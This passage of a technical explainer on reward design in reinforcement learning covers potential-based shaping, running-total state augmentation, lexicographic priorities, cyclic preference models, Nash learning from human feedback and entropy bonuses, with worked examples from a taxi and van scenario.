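to the reward, where Φ(s) is called the potential of s. Over two steps, from s0 to s1 to s2, the discounted bonuses add up to

γ·Φ(s1) − Φ(s0) + γ·(γ·Φ(s2) − Φ(s1)) = γ²·Φ(s2) − Φ(s0).

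The two terms in Φ(s1) cancel. Over n steps, every potential except the first and last cancels in the same way, which leaves γⁿ·Φ(sn) − Φ(s0). If the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, the first term shrinks to zero on an endless trajectory. Every policy then gets the same total bonus, −Φ(s0), from a given starting state.

Suppose the potential is minus the number of blocks to the depot, γ = 0.9, and each route starts two blocks away. Moving one block closer earns 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1, and moving back earns 0.9 × (−2) + 1 = −0.8. The table compares three routes.

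| Route | Bonuses | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the depot | 1.1, then 1 | 2 |
| Back and forth forever | 1.1, −0.8, 1.1, −0.8 and so on | 2 |
| Parked two blocks away | 0.2 at every step | 2 |

One loop still earns a bonus of 1.1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.38. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects the common claim that loops earn nothing. Looping is harmless because no route can earn a larger total bonus than the others.

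For trajectories that end, the potential needs to be zero in every final state. Otherwise the final state's potential remains in the total reward. If the engineer kept the distance-based potential for crashes, then without discounting, a crash one block from the depot would score one point more than a crash two blocks away.

Potential-based shaping keeps the whole ranking of policies from a given start, adds no memory and works with standard algorithms. Even an inaccurate potential leaves the ranking unchanged, and *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this to let an AI model that interprets images guide the design. A bad potential can still slow learning down. Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with these bonuses makes the same updates as one that starts with the potentials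 built into its estimates of how good each action is. If those initial estimates are poor, the learner has to correct them through experience.

Ng and colleagues also proved that if an engineer knows nothing about the environment, any other bonus that depends only on the move may make a worse policy optimal, apart from rescaling the whole reward. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a 2015 method for turning any Markov bonus into a changing potential, and a 2022 paper showing that this conversion can still alter the optimal policy. The 2022 paper's alternative is to shrink the bonus to zero by the end of training.

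The guarantee also weakens when training rescales rewards within groups. *TACO* (2026), which trains language models to use tools, adds a bonus equal to the change in potential between two points in a response. Because it applies the bonus under GRPO's normalisation, the paper presents the theorem as a reason to expect the method to be sound, not as a guarantee for the complete system.

Shaping leaves the original reward's faults in place. If the penalty for a crash is too small, it is still too small after the engineer rewrites every bonus.

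### Putting running totals in the state

Some goals depend on whether a trajectory's total reaches a threshold, as when the taxi company wants at least two rides on every shift. The agent needs a record of what it has already done, as it did for the product of rides. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, by Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, adds a number called the stock to the state. The stock starts at minus the target and grows with each reward.

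If the target is two rides, the stock starts at −2. Let f be the stock when it is negative and 0 otherwise, so that f measures the shortfall. Without discounting, the reward for each step is the change in f, as it was for the taxi's product. The first two rides earn 1 point each, and later rides earn nothing. If only meeting the target matters, f can instead be 1 when the stock is at least 0 and 0 otherwise, so that only the second ride earns a point.

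With discounting, the stock has to keep past rewards in the same units as future ones, so

new stock = (old stock + reward) / γ.

The function f must also satisfy

f(γ·c) = α·f(c) + (1−α)·f(0)

for every stock c, with a fixed α that is between 0 and 1 and is below 1 whenever γ is. The reward is then α·f(new stock) − f(old stock) + (1−α)·f(0). For the shortfall, α equals γ and f(0) is 0, so the reward is γ·f(new stock) − f(old stock). This is the shaping formula with f as the potential. Here it does affect the ranking, because the final potential isn't zero. The final shortfall is exactly what the company cares about.

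In endless tasks, Ávila Pires and colleagues' guarantee also requires that f change continuously with the stock. In their counterexample, any positive total counts as success, and at each step the agent can either take one point and stop or wait and earn nothing. Waiting one more step doesn't prevent success if the agent plans to take the point later, so it can wait forever and never succeed.

This repair makes the state larger by one number for each total that matters. But it also lets one trained agent pursue many targets, because changing the target only changes the starting stock. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained a single agent to finish the video game Pong with any of a range of requested scores.

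The stock also helps with a common measure of risk, the average return in the worst cases. Suppose a designer ranks policies by their average return in the worst half of outcomes. A certain 0 beats an even gamble between −1 and 2, whose worst half averages −1. If we mix each evenly with a certain 2, the worst halves average 0 and 0.5, so the order reverses and independence fails. However, the worst-half average equals the highest value, over all thresholds b, of b minus twice the expected shortfall below b. For each fixed threshold, the expected shortfall is an ordinary expected utility. An engineer can therefore train one agent for many thresholds and choose the best result. This finds the best policy, although the designer's ranking still violates independence.

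### Why running totals don't fix an expected budget

Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that, even with the stock in the state, an ordinary reward can reproduce an objective only if the objective is an expected utility. A budget on expected cost is not an expected utility because it violates the independence axiom.

The van's running total is 1 after a fast trip and 0 after a slow one. We can't tell from either total whether the average over possible trips is within 0.5, because the average also depends on trips that didn't happen. The company could limit each trip's cost to 0.5 instead, but this would rule out Fast and reduce the expected reward from 5.5 to 1.

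If the budget covers a whole year, the outcome can be the year instead of the trip. Suppose the van makes 1,000 trips and loses 20 points for each unit of total cost above 500. Replacing a slow trip with a fast one gains 9 points, so the van does best to drive fast exactly 500 times. Its state has to include the cost so far and the number of trips left. This goal satisfies the axioms, and it selects the right split without randomising, which no fixed penalty per trip could do. For budgets on long-run averages, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' method of keeping multipliers in the state serves a similar purpose.

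Protecting passengers on each trip still takes a limit on every trip, with the lower reward that it brings.

### Giving up continuity

A designer who will accept no trade-off between safety and speed can keep completeness, transitivity and independence and drop continuity. Shakerinava and colleagues extend Hausner's theorem to trajectories by adding a version of memorylessness. After any step x, the agent must either rank futures as it did before or be indifferent between all of them, as it would be if the run had ended. Preferences satisfy these four conditions if and only if

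u(x·h) = r(x) + Γ(x)·u(h),

where the utilities and rewards are lists in order of priority, and Γ(x) is a grid of multipliers. The grid allows a higher-priority entry to affect the entries below it, but never the reverse.

With one unacceptable outcome, the list has two entries. The first is minus the probability of disaster, and the second is the probability of safety times the expected utility if the agent stays safe. For example, a future with a 10% chance of disaster that is otherwise worth 10 has the list (−0.1, 9). If an uneventful step worth 5 comes before that future, the 5 counts only in the 90% of cases that end safely. Without discounting, the new list is (−0.1, 0.9 × 5 + 9), or (−0.1, 13.5).

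Shakerinava and colleagues prove that with finitely many states and actions, some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal from every starting state, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The proof requires each entry's own multiplier to be below 1, so it doesn't directly cover the version with one unacceptable outcome, where the multiplier on safety is exactly 1.

Estimated values almost never tie, so under a strict ranking of objectives, the lower priorities would almost never affect the choice of action. A different paper also called *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026) adds a tolerance to give them some influence. Its simulated car ranks five objectives: safety, risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. One network predicts a separate distribution of returns for each. Starting with safety, the car discards any action that falls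 short of another by more than the tolerance, then compares the remaining actions on the next objective.

They tested the car at junctions without traffic lights, against a similar learner trained on a weighted sum of the same rewards.

| Traffic density | Success, weighted sum | Success, priorities | Collisions, weighted sum | Collisions, priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.7% | 81.6% | 24.8% | 17.5% |
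| 0.75 | 51.3% | 67.9% | 47.2% | 31.4% |
| 1.0 | 43.4% | 63.7% | 53.8% | 35.3% |

The improvement is large, but a car that crashes in a third of its runs is far from ready for real roads. The weighted sum used one published set of weights, so better weights might have narrowed the gap. The results also depended heavily on the tolerance, and success in the densest traffic was only 45.5% when it was 0.4 instead of 0.2.

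A tolerance also has a theoretical drawback. It can bring back cycles, so a system that uses one gives up transitivity as well as continuity. Suppose actions X, Y and Z score 0.30, 0.15 and 0 on safety and 1, 2 and 3 on comfort, with a tolerance of 0.2. Y beats X and Z beats Y on comfort, because each pair is within the tolerance on safety, but X beats Z on safety. When all three are available, the car avoids the cycle by discarding Z before it considers comfort, so it chooses Y. Without X, it would choose Z.

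### Removing a cycle or living with it

Suppose people compare three answers to a question and prefer answer 1 to answer 2 in 90% of comparisons, answer 2 to answer 3 in 80%, and answer 3 to answer 1 in 55%. An engineer can drop a comparison, model the cycle, or choose a policy that does well despite it.

Dropping the fewest comparisons needed keeps ordinary rewards and training. Here one is enough, and the obvious choice is the 55% result because it has the smallest majority. That leaves the order 1, 2, 3. But the usual reward model, fitted to the other two results, then predicts that answer 1 beats answer 3 about 97% of the time, when it really wins 45%, so dropping the comparison changes the strength of the preference far more than its direction. The choice of which comparison to drop is also arbitrary when all the majorities are equal, and with many answers, finding the fewest comparisons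 to drop is NP-hard in general.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, keep the cycle and give it a term of its own. Their model predicts the log-odds that answer i beats answer j as

r(i) − r(j) + c(i, j),

where r is an ordinary reward and c is a cyclic term. In the example, rewards of 1.06, 0.13 and 0 for answers 1, 2 and 3 fit all three win rates if the cyclic term adds 1.26 in favour of 1 over 2, 2 over 3, and 3 over 1. To produce such terms, the model also gives each answer a direction in space, and c depends on the angles between directions. Three answers spaced a third of a turn apart can each beat the next.

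An earlier model that used only directions can't represent an answer that beats every member of a cycle in two dimensions. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any fixed number of dimensions, the model fails on some cycles. Adding a separate reward solves this, because the engineer can set the dominant answer's reward high enough to outweigh the cyclic term.

On RewardBench 2, which tests how well models judge answers, the combined model outperformed both the ordinary reward model and the directions-only model, by a modest 1.23% with a small Gemma model. Better predictions still don't determine which answer to give when every answer loses to another.

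In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) answer that question with game theory. They train a model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then look for the policy with the highest win rate against its toughest opponent. At least one such policy always exists, and it wins at least half the time against every other policy, counting ties as half a win. In the example, it gives answers 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 40%, 7% and 53%. Answer 3, the most frequent, came last after the engineer dropped a comparison.

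The equilibrium also changes smoothly when opinions shift. In one of Munos and colleagues' examples, three groups of people have preferences that together form a cycle. If the groups make up 32.3%, 33.8% and 33.8% of the population, maximising a reward gives one answer every time. If the population shifts a few percentage points towards the first group, it gives a different answer every time. The equilibrium gives each answer about a third of the time in both cases.

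Training could still oscillate around the equilibrium. Munos and colleagues prevent this with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which makes the equilibrium unique. In each round, the policy competes against a blend of itself and the reference model. They prove that the latest policy converges, with an error bound that roughly halves when the number of rounds doubles. In a text-summarisation experiment, an AI judge preferred their best version to a conventionally trained model 60% of the time. They don't present this result as proof that their method is better, because the two methods used different models of human preferences.

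Nash learning gives an optimal policy but does not restore the axioms. If each answer in a cycle beats the next 80% of the time, the worst-case win rate is 20% for any single answer and 50% for an even mix of them. The mix therefore scores strictly higher under the objective than any of its parts, which violates independence.

### Limiting where independence applies

An entropy bonus makes an agent strictly prefer some random choices too. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) argues that this reward needs no repair, because independence should apply to chance but not to the agent's own choices. A lottery decided by the environment is worth the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' values, but an agent that makes the choice itself could still change its mind, and this freedom can have value.

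Pitis therefore applies the vNM axioms only to lotteries over plans that don't randomise. Dynamic consistency then gives the usual relation between the value of an action and the value of what follows. Two further axioms govern choices among three or more actions:

- **Irrelevant alternatives.** The ratio between two actions' probabilities depends only on the difference between their values. An action's probability depends only on how much value the agent would lose if that action became unavailable.
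- **Monotonicity.** Better actions are more likely, and improving an action never makes the agent worse off.

The first condition makes the ratio an exponential function. If going from action a to b multiplies the probability by one factor and going from b to c by another, the step from a to c must multiply it by their product, while the differences in value add up. Only exponentials turn sums into products in this way. The condition on lost value then determines the entropy bonus. For some positive β, each action's probability is proportional to exp(β·Q), where Q is its value, and the situation as a whole is worth

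V = (1/β)·log(exp(β·Q1) + ... + exp(β·Qn)).

Suppose the van's penalty is exactly 9, so Fast and Slow are each worth 1, and β is 5. A coin toss between them that someone else imposes is worth 1. Choosing freely between them adds an entropy bonus of 0.2 × log 2, or about 0.14, for a total of about 1.14.

This account changes neither the reward nor the training, but it depends on accepting the new axioms. Pitis calls accepting them a design choice about whether an agent should value its own ability to choose. An agent that will learn nothing before it acts gains little from being able to change its mind, yet it gets the same bonus as an agent that will learn something.

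The axiom about irrelevant alternatives also fails when options are near-duplicates. If a language model chooses between ten paraphrases of one response and a single different response, all equally good, it gives one of the paraphrases 91% of the time. Grouping the paraphrases and making the model half as sensitive to differences between groups as to differences within them lowers this to 76%. No axiom determines β. Doubling the reward and halving β gives the same policy, so a designer has to choose the two together.

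### Matching each failure to a repair

The table lists the lightest repair for each failure, giving priority to repairs that keep the designer's preferences.

| Failure | Lightest repair | Cost or remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences fit a utility but no weights | Add a signal, such as a product | Another weight to choose, and running totals if the signal combines totals |
| A guidance bonus changes the best policy | Use potential-based shaping | Learning may be slow if the potential is poor |
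| Each trajectory must reach a threshold | Add running totals to the state | A larger state |
| A minimum or product of expected totals breaks independence | Apply the function to each trajectory's totals | Running totals, and a different goal if averages were what mattered |
| A budget on expected cost breaks independence and continuity | Apply the budget to a whole run of trips and record the cost so far | Single trips can exceed the average |
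| Signals have different discount factors | Carry the weights forward | Early preferences govern later choices |
| A third answer reverses the order of two others | Add the signals before normalising | The signal that varies most can dominate |
| No trade-off with safety is acceptable | Rank a list of rewards by priority | Lower priorities rarely matter without a tolerance |
| Pooled comparisons form a cycle with one weak link | Drop the weakest comparison | The reward misstates how close that comparison was |
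| Pooled comparisons form a cycle with no weak link | Seek a randomised equilibrium | Independence still fails |
| Some comparisons have no answer | Leave them open and record rejected options | Extra memory |
| An entropy bonus breaks independence | Apply independence only to chance | Near-duplicate options get too much probability |
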